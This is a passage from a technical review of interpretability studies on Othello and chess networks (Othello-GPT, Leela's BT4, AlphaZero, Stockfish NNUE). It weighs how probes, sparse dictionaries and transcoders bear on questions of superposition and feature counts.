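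A tensor product keeps track of which piece is on which square by multiplying the parts. Each square *s* has a vector *r*ₛ, each kind of content *c* has a vector *f*_*c*, and the whole board becomes a table of numbers:

*B* = Σₛ *r*ₛ *f*_*y*(*s*)ᵀ

Here *y*(*s*) is the content of square *s*. To test whether square *s* contains *c*, one calculates *r*ₛᵀ*B* *f*_*c*.

This arrangement saves no dimensions by itself. If the 64 square vectors are perpendicular and so are the 12 piece vectors, the table has 64 × 12 = 768 numbers, one for each fact. To fit into 512 dimensions, the squares or the pieces must have overlapping vectors. If the squares took up 52 dimensions, for example, the pieces could have at most nine, because 52 × 10 is 520. Shared parts can explain how a chess network organises its overlapping directions, but they do not remove the overlap.

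Lee and colleagues tested the idea on Othello-GPT, which already had plenty of dimensions. Their 104-number probe combines 52 dimensions for squares with two for a square's content to approximately reconstruct the 192 directions of an ordinary linear probe. When they used the probe's components to edit the network's representation of the board, the predicted moves changed almost exactly as the rules required. The probe used only modestly fewer dimensions than a standard method of compressing the linear probe, which needed 120 for the same accuracy.

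A tensor product probe's high accuracy does not show that Othello-GPT itself uses shared parts. As a control, Lee and colleagues gave every pair of square and content its own random vector and added up the vectors for each board. The probe read these artificial activations with 99% accuracy, even though they had no shared parts.

Othello-GPT seems to have some spatial structure that appears in the geometry of the square vectors but not in its 192 directions taken separately. In the probe trained on Othello-GPT, about 60% of a square's nearest vectors belonged to adjacent squares on the board. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, compared with 24% in the control.

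Similar evidence for chess would help show how the network represents the 736 facts. One could fit a tensor product probe without any examples of, say, a black knight on a3, then test whether it recognises that knight from what it learned about other knights and other pieces on a3. Success would suggest that the network builds such combinations from shared parts, and failure that it represents each one separately.

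### A small Othello network with a large dictionary

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) uses a smaller network and a relatively larger dictionary. The network plays on a 6×6 board and has six layers, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and 512 MLP neurons per layer. It was trained on about 5.7 million random games, and 99.62% of its top-ranked moves are legal. Linear probes predict the board state from its activations with up to 98% accuracy.

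Zhang trained a transcoder for each MLP layer and an SAE for the residual stream after each layer. Each dictionary had 8,192 entries, or 64 for every dimension of the residual stream. Each entry stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold. Replacing activations with the output of any one dictionary lowered the network's accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points.

To interpret the entries, Zhang fitted decision trees that predicted from about 700 yes-or-no facts whether an entry was on. The facts included the contents of each square, recent moves, flipped discs and the stage of the game. The transcoder results, with layers numbered from 0, were:

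| Layer | Live entries | Entries tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 | Entries needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 543 | 258 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 291 |
| 1 | 820 | 444 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 205 |
| 2 | 1,075 | 647 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 743 |
| 3 | 1,422 | 896 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 301 |
| 4 | 896 | 542 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 265 |
| 5 | 3,151 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 800 |

Live entries are those that fire at least once. The percentages are shares of the entries tested, which exclude those that were on or off in too few examples. The last column gives the smallest number of entries that kept accuracy at or close to 99.5% when Zhang removed the least active ones first.

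Features in layer 0 were often very simple. One, for example, was active until a player used either of two particular squares. In later layers, more features depended on several facts at once, and the share that decision trees fit with an F1 above 0.99 fell steadily. For the SAEs, this share also fell, from 35.8% to 6.8%. With a cut-off of 0.90, however, the transcoder's last layer had a higher share than layers 2 to 4. Zhang cautions that many of those fits come from trees too deep for a person to understand easily.

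The scores may also be higher than they would be in ordinary games, because the trees were trained on samples with equal numbers of "on" and "off" positions. Suppose an entry is on in 1% of positions, and a tree correctly classifies 99% of both the "on" and "off" positions. Its F1 would be 0.99 on a balanced sample but about 0.66 on ordinary positions, where half of its positive predictions would be wrong.

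All six layers have more live entries than neurons, but this is weak evidence of packing, partly because some entries are duplicates. One entry in layer 2, which detected a nearly full board, had 29 duplicates. In four of the six layers, the number of entries needed to predict legal moves was also well below 512, so each of those entries could in principle have had its own neuron. Every layer did need more entries than the residual stream's 128 dimensions, so the entries' output directions must overlap. Whether a layer has more than 128 distinct features depends on how many of the remaining entries are duplicates or finer versions of one another.

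Zhang also tested whether the network uses the entries. In one position, swapping the layer-0 entries for "the latest move is 32" and "the latest move is 18" raised the probability of a move that would be legal after 18 but not after 32 from 0.05% to 14.1%. In another, switching off nine layer-4 entries about one square raised the probability of a move that was legal only on the altered board from 0.02% to 7.4%. The same intervention in layer 2 or 3 had almost no effect, perhaps because other entries or later layers compensated. All six interventions used positions from a single game, so they show that some entries matter, but not how many.

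### Do polysemantic neurons explain the lower scores?

Singh and colleagues fitted decision trees to the 8×8 network's neurons, and Zhang describes these trees as limited to an R-squared of about 0.8. Sparse dictionaries score higher, but this comparison does not support Zhang's argument that polysemantic neurons largely caused the limit.

Unlike F1, which depends only on whether a unit is on, R-squared also depends on how strongly it fires. Suppose a unit is off in half of positions, and its activation is spread evenly between 0 and 2 in the rest. A tree that always predicts correctly whether the unit is on, but can't predict how strongly, has an F1 of 1 and an R-squared of 0.6. A unit with exactly one meaning could therefore have a perfect F1 and still fall below the R-squared cut-off of 0.7 that Singh and colleagues used.

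Zhang also allowed up to ten questions on each path through a tree, while Singh and colleagues allowed four, and the longer list of facts made it possible to describe things like the stage of the game. The networks had different boards, widths and numbers of layers. The dictionary scores were not always high. In layer 4 of the small network, where probes decoded the board most accurately, only 4.1% of transcoder entries had an F1 above 0.99.

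A fair test would fit the same trees to the 512 neurons in each layer of the 6×6 network, turn their activations into on/off values, and use the same measure for neurons and dictionary entries. If the neurons still did much worse, polysemanticity would be a plausible explanation. Zhang did not include this comparison.

### How the results depend on the layer and the SAE

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, looked for SAE features throughout an eight-layer Othello network. They trained SAEs from ten random starts and mapped which squares' contents the best features could predict. Corners and edges stood out on the maps for the first layer, while those for the second and fourth showed more activity around the centre.

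Du and colleagues also searched for features that track "stability", meaning that a disc can never flip again. The strongest matches were in layers 2 to 4, numbering from 1, but they changed with the random seed. The researchers acknowledge that these features may detect simpler properties, such as occupied corners and edges. A disc in a corner can never be flipped, so a feature that detects occupied corners also predicts stability there. In both runs, one feature in layer 2 predicted stability for exactly 24 squares, the number of edge squares other than corners. The labels are also imperfect, because they count any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, even if the two differ in colour. A black disc beside a white corner would be labelled stable, although White could flip it by playing on its other side.

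The type of SAE can matter even when dictionary size and sparsity are similar. Cao and colleagues compared eight types trained on the same layer of Othello-GPT. All had 8,192 dictionary entries, with between 184 and 260 active at a time. Their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so a low score can come from the SAE rather than the network.

Cao and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect illegal moves. They measured how far the network's activations moved from one turn to the next and compared this with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game. Unusually short steps tended to indicate an illegal move, with an AUROC of 0.68. Measuring the steps in the activations of the best SAE raised this to 0.75, while some other SAE types gave no such improvement. A linear probe trained on labelled examples of legal and illegal moves did much better, reaching 0.94.

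### What a large dictionary proves

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many of the most active entries in transcoder dictionaries are close copies of single neurons. They studied 13 publicly available transcoders for language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and called an entry a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron in the same layer. The finding bears on superposition because a dictionary with thousands of interpretable entries is often taken as evidence that a layer packs thousands of features into fewer neurons.

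Neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but fired much more often than other entries. In the late layers of the Gemma models, their share of the dictionary rose from 5.9% in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. Their share of all activations rose from 57.9% to 82.8%.

Neuron features were the dictionary entries most likely to reappear when training started from a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders of several sizes on one layer of a Gemma model. In a transcoder with about 32,000 entries, 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. In one with a million entries, only 22,000 had a match, which is roughly the number of neurons in the layer, counting positive and negative activations separately.

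Neuron features accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the real layer on how small input changes affect the output. In one type of transcoder, many of the other entries had stayed close to their random starting directions. Such entries can help reproduce a layer's output without corresponding to anything the layer computes.

The neurons may still be polysemantic. Their highest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder entries, but their weaker activations were more mixed. A typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron, so the transcoder may be isolating the neuron's clearest uses. The transcoders also captured some patterns that single neurons did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best entry and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The entry's strongest activation was on the right phrase 76% of the time,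 while the neuron's almost never was.

Their experiments used language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, so the proportions may be quite different in a small Othello network. This would be easy to check in the 6×6 network, which has only 512 neurons per layer to compare against each dictionary. If the simple entries in layer 0 matched single neurons and reappeared in dictionaries trained from different random seeds, the high F1 scores there would be evidence that those neurons already represented one feature each. Entries that reappeared without matching a neuron would be better candidates for features in superposition, especially if ablating them changed the moves their descriptions predicted.

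## Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero

Chess engines give their networks the board directly, so the networks don't have to reconstruct it from a list of moves. But the networks have to evaluate how good moves are, which takes many more concepts than identifying legal ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, and volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero.

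In both engines, one network takes a position and produces two main outputs, a policy that gives each possible move a probability and a value that estimates the result of the game. Each output has its own final layers, called a head, on top of a shared body. A tree search then explores possible continuations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that the policy guides which moves the search tries, while the value rates the positions it reaches. The engine plays the move that the search visited most. Training adjusts the policy towards the search's choices and the value towards the results of the games, so the network gets better at judging positions without a search. The studies below examine what the network represents rather than the search, although Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found evidence that one of Leela's networks had learned some look-ahead of its own.

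### A vector for each square

Leela's older networks were convolutional, so each step combined information only from neighbouring squares. Information from a1 needed at least seven steps to reach h8. The newer networks are transformers that treat the 64 squares as tokens, and attention can move information between any two squares in one step. Each token initially encodes the piece on its square in the current position and the previous seven. The input is always arranged from the point of view of the player to move. The policy head scores a move by comparing a vector from the starting square with a vector from the destination. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes this design in detail.

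BT4 is the network that researchers have decomposed most fully. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that BT4 has 191.3 million parameters, 15 layers, a 1,024-dimensional residual stream, and 1,536 neurons in each MLP layer, or 23,040 neurons in all.

BT4 has a separate 1,024-dimensional vector for each square, or 65,536 numbers for the whole board at each layer. All the squares share the same weights, so one direction can mean "an opponent's knight stands here" on any square, whereas a network that reads the moves as text has to distinguish a knight on f3 from a knight on g5 within a single vector. To describe its own square, a token only has to distinguish 12 kinds of piece, rather than the 736 piece-on-square facts, and these fit easily. Each token also starts with a compressed summary of the whole board, so it may represent pieces on other squares too. Even so, if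 BT4 has to pack features together, the likely cause is the number of attacks, threats and plans it represents rather than the position of the pieces.

Experiments by the Leela Chess Zero team give some reason to doubt that neurons are in short supply. Making the MLP layers up to four times as wide as the residual stream hardly improved play. If crowding in these layers caused errors that weakened play, extra neurons should have helped. The team suspects that chess transformers don't rely much on their MLP layers.

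### Sparse dictionaries for a whole network

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained a sparse dictionary for every MLP and attention layer in BT4. (They are a different group from the Lin and others who studied Othello-GPT.) They used transcoders for the MLP layers and a similar method, low-rank sparse attention, for the attention layers. In low-rank sparse attention, each feature reads one number from every square, weights these numbers by the attention each square receives, and writes the total along one direction. One such feature is active on the squares that the player's bishop can reach, and most of its activation comes from the bishop's own square.

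Each dictionary has 16,384 features, 16 for every dimension of the residual stream, and allows 30 to be active on each square. With 15 layers of each kind, there are 491,520 features in total. This number depends on the chosen dictionary size, so it doesn't measure how many features BT4 itself has. The dictionaries are imperfect substitutes for the layers. They explain more than 60% of the variance in every layer's output, but the attention dictionaries do noticeably worse in the middle of the network.

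### How consistent the units looked to chess players

To compare features with neurons, Lin and colleagues asked three chess players to rate them without knowing which was which. One player had an Elo rating above 2100, one above 2000 and one above 1000, so two were strong club players and one was closer to a beginner. They rated how consistently each unit responded, and how complex its pattern seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores were:

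| Unit | Consistency | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLP neuron | 2.05 | 1.45 |
| Transcoder feature | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Sparse attention feature | 3.73 | 2.54 |

The players did not see which squares the attention features drew on. Seeing those squares would normally make the features easier to interpret, so 3.73 may be too low.

The gap between neurons and transcoder features in BT4 resembles the one that Bricken and colleagues found in their small language model, even though BT4 only plays chess. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, simple rules describe hundreds of neurons. The BT4 result is the clearest evidence so far that training on a single game does not guarantee readable neurons. But it comes from three players' ratings of one network, and Lin and colleagues report only averages, not the number of units rated or how closely the players agreed.

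A low consistency score also does not prove that a neuron mixes separate features. The neuron might respond to one thing that the players did not recognise, which is quite possible because BT4 beat a player rated above 2100 by five games to nil without search. It could also track a graded quantity, such as how open the position is, and so be active in positions that look unrelated. Or it could be one part of a feature that the network spreads over many neurons.

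The comparison may also favour transcoders because training forces each transcoder feature to be inactive on most squares, and a unit that fires rarely is often easier to describe. The ratings don't test whether a neuron affects the output through each of its apparent meanings, as the stricter definition of a polysemantic neuron requires.

### Checking features against rules

Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for 21 features and tested them on up to 1,000 activations each. A feature counted as active on a square if it exceeded 10% of its maximum activation. The results included:

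| Layer and type | Rule for the square | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, transcoder | Holds an opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| 6, transcoder | Holds a piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| 8, attention | The player's bishop can reach it | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| 5, transcoder | The queens can be exchanged there | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| 1, transcoder | The opponent's queen threatens mate there | 67.0% | 10.0% |
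| 14, transcoder | The network's preferred move starts there | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The knight feature shows the advantage of treating squares as tokens, because one feature covers the whole board. The starting-square feature in the last layer is harder to interpret. Its precision of 88% is far above chance, since only one of the 64 squares is the start of the preferred move, but it misses more than 98% of these starting squares.

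One explanation is feature splitting. If each feature for starting squares covered a separate 1.7% of cases, covering all cases would take about 59 features, and one property would appear in the dictionary 59 times. Another explanation is that the rule is too broad. A feature for "a rook that is about to move to an open file" would also have high precision and low recall under this rule, but the network might really use that distinction. The two explanations imply different numbers of features. One way to tell them apart would be to check whether the features that divide up a property have different effects on later layers.

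The 21 features were also hand-picked from nearly half a million. Lin and colleagues say that other features remained hard to interpret, particularly those active on many squares, but do not say what share of the dictionary these make up. They suggest that some of these features may come from errors in the dictionaries, and others from properties that need more than one direction.

Monroe and colleagues reduced this selection problem with a second chess dictionary. They trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on two middle layers of an early version of MAIA-3, a chess transformer that predicts human moves. They annotated the first 20 features from each transcoder layer rather than choosing good examples. This is close to a random sample because the order is arbitrary. Many features were recognisable chess patterns such as forks and pins, and some became clear only after the researchers saw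 which squares activated them. They describe the features as highly interpretable, but call the results preliminary and did not rate the network's neurons for comparison.

### A mate in one

In the main case study by Lin and colleagues, White can checkmate immediately by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen on h3. A bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from recapturing. BT4 gave the mating move a probability of only 28.75%. It gave a higher probability, 35.8%, to capturing the knight with a pawn, and 26.1% to a queen exchange on d7. This failure is unusual, as BT4 solved 99.6% of a sample of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

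The researchers found three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When they blocked only the contribution from d3 in all three features, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 23.35%. They then tried a stronger intervention called steering, which changes the residual stream *h* by adding a multiple of a feature's contribution:

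*h′* = *h* + *α*(*aW*)

Here *a* is the feature's activation, *W* is the direction it writes to, and *α* sets the steering strength. An *α* of −1 removes the feature's contribution, while −2 reverses its sign. Steering against the three features with *α* = −2 reduced the probability of the mating move to 0.7%.

The collapse shows that the direction matters for this move, but it doesn't show that the three features normally supply nearly all of the move's probability. If other features write the same information in roughly the same amount, a value of −2 may cancel their contribution too. A value of −2 may also put the network in a state that no real position produces.

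One attention feature in layer 0 marks squares that an opponent's rook defends along a rank. It was active on g7, where the knight stands, but not on h7. In another intervention, the researchers copied this activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn. The probability of mate fell to 9.32%, and several later features related to queen attacks on h7 weakened or switched off completely.

A feature for the player's own pawns had an even larger effect. Removing White's g2 pawn raised the probability of mate to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but removing this feature's activation on g2 raised it to 90.6%. The close match is good evidence that the feature is BT4's main representation of that pawn.

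Lin and colleagues explain the effect as follows. The pawn protects the queen on h3, so without the pawn there is more reason to move the queen. Removing the pawn feature weakened a later feature for queen exchanges by 37%. But steering against that later feature, with *α* = −2, added only 3.62 percentage points to the probability of mate, so that feature explains little of the rise of about 62 points.

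### One property in several layers

The three bishop features do almost the same job in different layers, and removing any one of them has little effect. Lin and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. To check that the features were similar, they projected the direction each one writes to onto the final residual stream, then compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.97 between the features in layers 7 and 8, and 0.82 and 0.84 between each of these and the feature in layer 1. Random pairs averaged 0.17.

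In cross-layer superposition, one property has several dictionary entries in different layers. These entries mean nearly the same thing, so their directions overlap and their contributions add together, which strengthens the signal. This differs from ordinary superposition, where a layer has more features than dimensions and unrelated features can interfere with one another because their directions overlap.

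The two phenomena also distort feature counts in opposite directions. With ordinary superposition, a network has more features than its width would indicate. With cross-layer superposition, adding up the dictionary entries in every layer gives too high a count, since the bishop's control of h7 would be counted three times. A network can have both, but the case study demonstrates only cross-layer superposition.

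### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a useful comparison because its training included no human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a convolutional network with 20 main layers that each hold 256 numbers for every square, or 16,384 per layer. Each layer ends with a ReLU, so these numbers are the activations of individual neurons.

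McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes for concepts taken from the engine Stockfish, along with 116 of their own, such as forks, pins and contested files. A penalty made each probe rely on few neurons. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw input and on random targets. Many human concepts became much easier for the probes to detect as AlphaZero trained. Probes could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an R-squared above 0.75 from the tenth layer, and could also detect whether the opponent was threatening mate.

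Because these probes worked with a small fraction of the neurons, McGrath and colleagues suggest that parts of the network specialise in particular functions. But the probes reveal little about the total number of features. There are far fewer concepts on the list than the network's 16,384 dimensions, so each concept could have had its own dimension. Several concepts may also depend on the same features. For example, much of Stockfish's overall score comes from which pieces each side has left.

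Probes for threats and material imbalances were most accurate in early layers and much less accurate in later ones. The network may use these features for an intermediate calculation and then discard them, or it may encode them nonlinearly in later layers. If it discards them, their dimensions become available for other features, and the whole network could have many more features than any one layer has to represent.

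McGrath and colleagues also looked for structure without labels. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the 256 numbers for each square as a sum of a few recurring patterns, with no negative weights. Some patterns were clear, such as one in the first layer that showed diagonal moves of up to three squares and one in the third that showed how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Most patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

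This method cannot reveal superposition, because McGrath and colleagues set the number of patterns at 36 per layer, far below the layer's 256 dimensions. If a layer represents more than 36 features, the patterns must combine some features or omit them. An unreadable pattern may therefore result from the method, although they note that it could also represent something too complex to understand without tracing the earlier layers.

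The researchers then used 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games to measure which pieces tended to be present when each neuron was active. One neuron aligned with e4 seemed to respond to two patterns, a bishop or queen on d5 and a rook or queen on e3. The neuron may simply detect that a neighbouring piece controls e4, even though the two patterns make it look polysemantic. The d5 square is diagonally next to e4 and e3 is directly below it, so each of these pieces could move to e4 or attack a piece there. As in Othello, the choice of labels affects how many meanings a neuron seems to have.

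### Concepts that people have not named

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that human players do not use. For each position where AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to others, they looked for a vector with few large entries that gave a higher value at each step of the preferred line than at the same step of the rejected ones. For plans that avoid something harmful, they reversed the comparison.

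This produced many candidate vectors, most of which were not useful. To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions, then checked whether its moves improved on new ones. The procedure for choosing the earlier version removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter kept only concepts that could be reconstructed better from activations in AlphaZero's own games than from activations in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters, so a vector that separates good play from bad is not necessarily a general concept.

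Four grandmasters then studied puzzles based on some of the remaining concepts. One concept combined restricting the opponent's pieces with creating small weaknesses, for example by attacking with a bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreating. After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, all four found its move more often in new puzzles, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's calculations, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier puzzles. The result still suggests that a list of named chess concepts leaves out some of what AlphaZero represents.

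Schut and colleagues also estimated how many concepts the network uses in AlphaZero's games and in human games. They recorded its activations for 17,184 positions from each. They then calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions it covers. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The inputs had almost the same rank, 728 and 730, so the difference does not come from a wider range of piece arrangements.

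Schut and colleagues treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, but rank cannot show whether a layer has more features than dimensions. Three features pointing 120 degrees apart in a two-neuron layer have a rank of only 2, and activations in layer 19 cannot have a rank above 16,384. Rank also counts the same feature separately on different squares. Averaged over the board, 8,269 directions is about 129 per square, half of the 256 available. The layer therefore did not use all its dimensions on these positions, which weakens the case that it had to pack features together, although features could still overlap within the part of the space it used.

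### Contrasting good and bad lines

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, combined this comparison of good and bad lines with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE trains on a convolutional Leela network's activations for a starting position, paired with those for a later position from either a good line or a worse one. It divides its dictionary into shared features, *c*, and contrasting features, *d*, and adds a term to the loss:

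‖*c*⁺ − *c*⁻‖₁ + ‖*d*⁺ ⊙ *d*⁻‖₁

The plus and minus signs mark the good line and the worse line. The first part penalises shared features whose activations differ between the two lines. The second multiplies each contrasting feature's activations in the two lines, so it penalises features that are active in both. If this works, the contrasting features should represent whatever makes one plan better than the other.

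The separation was weak. A linear classifier used to tell good lines from worse ones had an F1 of 0.566 with the contrasting features and 0.537 with the shared features. Random guessing on balanced data would score 0.5. Poupart describes features that seem to concern piece safety and rook threats, but acknowledges choosing these examples by hand.

The dictionary is an even less reliable guide to how many features the network has. Of the shared features, 153 were active less than 0.1% of the time, while 177 features across both groups were active more than 10% of the time. Poupart also found that some shared features had overfitted to particular lines of play and worked rather like lookup tables. Each of these adds to the dictionary's count, even if the network has no separate feature for that line.

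## Stockfish's evaluation network

Stockfish, the chess engine that has dominated recent computer championships, relies on search much more than Leela does. When it first used a neural network, it examined about 50 million positions a second, compared with 40,000 for Leela, according to cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*. The network only scores the positions at the end of each line the search explores, without suggesting moves, so it has to be very fast.

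The design, NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network" with the initials reversed), comes from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Stockfish NNUE*, a Chess Programming Wiki article, credits Yu Nasu with introducing the design in 2018. A developer known as Nodchip brought it to Stockfish in 2019, and it first appeared in an official release in September 2020.

### A first layer updated move by move

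The 2020 network receives two descriptions of the board, one from each king's point of view. Each description has 41,024 yes-or-no inputs. An input combines the king's square with the type and square of another piece, for example a king on g1 and a knight of the same side on f3. There are ten types of piece besides the kings, five for each side, so each king square has 64 × 10 = 640 inputs. An unused input left over from shogi brings the total for each king square to 641, and 64 × 641 is 41,024.

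In each description, every piece other than a king turns on one input, so at most 30 of the 41,024 inputs are on at once. The inputs label pieces as "mine" or "theirs", much as Othello-GPT learned to do with discs. They leave out castling rights and en passant, so this network cannot have an en passant feature like the one in the chess transformer that reads moves as text.

The first layer has 256 units for each king. Every input has a column of 256 weights, and the layer adds up the columns for the inputs that are on. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the engine subtracts one column and adds another, which is much faster than starting again. If the knight captures a piece, the engine also subtracts that piece's column. When a king moves, every active input for that king changes, so the engine must add up as many as 30 columns again.

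The engine then joins the two sets of 256 sums, with those of the player to move placed first, and clips each sum to between 0 and 127. Clipping acts on each number separately, so these units are neurons in the strict sense. The 512 clipped values feed a layer of 32 units, then another of 32, and finally a single output. The first layer has about 10.5 million weights, while the rest of the network has about 17,500.

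### How much the inputs have to share

A king stands on only one square at a time, so inputs for different king squares are never on together and can share dimensions without interference. For one king square, 640 inputs share 256 units, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. The ratio of all inputs to the units for each king is 160 to 1, which exaggerates how much packing the layer needs. At most 30 of the 640 inputs are on at once, or 4.7%, and the share falls as players capture pieces.

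A share of 4.7% is well below the toy autoencoder's one-third threshold for packing two on/off features. At 4.7%, packing them causes only about a tenth of the loss from dropping one. Most of Stockfish's inputs are therefore rare enough to pack, although some, such as a pawn in front of a castled king, are much more common than average.

When 30 inputs are on at once, small overlaps can still add up. The calculation used for the chess transformer's 736 facts, applied to 640 inputs in 256 dimensions, gives a typical interference of about 0.27, and about 19 of the 640 readings would be wrong.

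The layer's other half describes the same pieces from the other king's point of view, using different columns. Together, the two halves have 512 units for about 600 facts, excluding impossible placements. This is only mild packing, at 1.2 facts per unit. Typical interference could then be as low as 0.09, and errors would almost disappear. In principle, the sums in the 2020 network could therefore encode nearly the whole board before clipping.

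### Wider layers and new inputs

Later versions changed the ratio a great deal. They include kings among the pieces, which gives 11 × 64 = 704 inputs for each king square, or 45,056 in total in the Stockfish 14 design that the Chessprogramming wiki describes. In August 2021, developers began mirroring the board so that the king always stands on files e to h, which halved the number of king squares (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005*, 2021). The change also doubled the width of the first layer and halved that of the next. A later copy of Stockfish's source code has an even wider first layer.

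| Design | Inputs per king | First-layer units per king | Inputs per unit, for one king square | Units in the next layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 41,024 | 256 | 2.5 | 32 |
| Stockfish 14 | 45,056 | 512 | 1.4 | 16 |
| August 2021 | 22,528 | 1,024 | 0.7 | 8 |
| Later source code | 22,528 | 3,072 | 0.2 | 15 |

From August 2021, the first layer had more units than there were inputs for any one king square. Each of those inputs could have had its own unit, with the same units reused for different king squares. The argument that the layer must pack piece positions into fewer units therefore applies only to the earlier networks.

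Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) describes "threat inputs", which developers added in November 2025. Each represents a pair of pieces in which one attacks the other's square. The network now receives "the knight on f3 attacks the queen on d4" as an input, whereas it previously had to derive the attack from two separate facts. The change added about 14 Elo points in one test, which suggests that the older network was missing some of these combinations or representing them poorly.

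Threat inputs also make the first layer crowded again. A knight has 336 possible moves on an empty board. With two knight colours and ten types of target besides kings, knight attacks alone could take up to 6,720 inputs, more than twice the 3,072 units in the later source code. Few of these inputs can be on at once, since each side usually has at most two knights.

Stockfish 18 was the first release with threat inputs. Stockfish 19, the current release, removes some redundant threat inputs and adds inputs for pairs of pawns. Its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network. The data cover only chess, but they contain far more positions than the datasets used to train most of the small networks that researchers have studied.

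### Why compressed inputs do not prove superposition

A layer with fewer units than inputs must give some inputs overlapping directions, even if its weights are random. Superposition also requires that a decoder can recover the inputs. Training rewards the toy autoencoder for recovering its inputs, but Stockfish's network only has to produce a score, so it can discard anything that does not affect the score.

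A network that only counted material, with a knight and a bishop each worth three pawns, could give every knight and bishop input the same weight on a single unit. A total of six could then come from two knights, two bishops or one of each, and no decoder could recover which. Hundreds of inputs would share one dimension, but the unit would represent only the material count, so nothing would be in superposition.

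The number of inputs is also a poor guide to the number of features, because engineers chose how to divide up the inputs. In the 2020 design, "my knight is on f3" has a separate input for each square the king can occupy. If training gave all these inputs nearly identical columns of weights, the network would have one feature for more than 60 inputs.

Researchers could test for packing by probing the first layer for each piece, with random weights as a control, and checking that editing the activations changes the score as adding or removing the piece would. A positive result would show only that the layer packs piece positions. Concepts such as an exposed king or a dangerous passed pawn (one with no enemy pawns able to stop it) depend on several inputs, so researchers would have to look for them separately.

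### Which concepts probes can read

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, looked for chess concepts in the evaluation network of Stockfish 14.1, which uses the mirrored inputs introduced in August 2021. Stockfish still had its older handwritten evaluation, which added up 13 terms, including material, king safety, mobility, passed pawns and threats, so the researchers could calculate each term for any position. They also used simpler facts, such as whether a side had doubled pawns or connected rooks. McGrath and colleagues had taken concepts from the same evaluation to probe AlphaZero.

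The researchers sampled 100,000 positions from a dataset generated by Leela. They trained linear probes on the network's inputs and on the activations after the first hidden layer. Comparing the two sets of probes helps separate what the network has learned from what the input format already makes easy to read. They did not probe the later layers, where the information is more compressed and the calculation depends on how many pieces remain.

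Pálsson and Björnsson found that every concept they tested was easier to read after the first layer than from the inputs. They plot the accuracies but don't tabulate them. Accuracy for "winnable", a term that lowers the score in endings known to be hard to win, was more than four times as high after the first layer. Accuracy for "space", which measures how many central squares a side controls safely, hardly changed.

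The difference fits how much each concept matters to the score. The researchers estimated each term's contribution to predicting the network's output at 0.412 for material, the largest, 0.187 for "winnable", the second largest, and only 0.002 for "space". The probes also read "winnable" and passed pawns more accurately when few pieces were left, while they read material well throughout the game.

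The study did not test the same layer in an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the fourfold improvement came from learning. "Winnable" depends on combinations of pieces, such as the two sides having bishops on opposite-coloured squares, and clipping can make combinations easier to read even with random weights.

The list of concepts is also incomplete. Pálsson and Björnsson report that a weighted sum of the handwritten terms explains less than half of the variation in the network's scores. The contributions in their table should add up to the share explained, but they total about 0.75. Both figures leave a substantial part of the variation unexplained.

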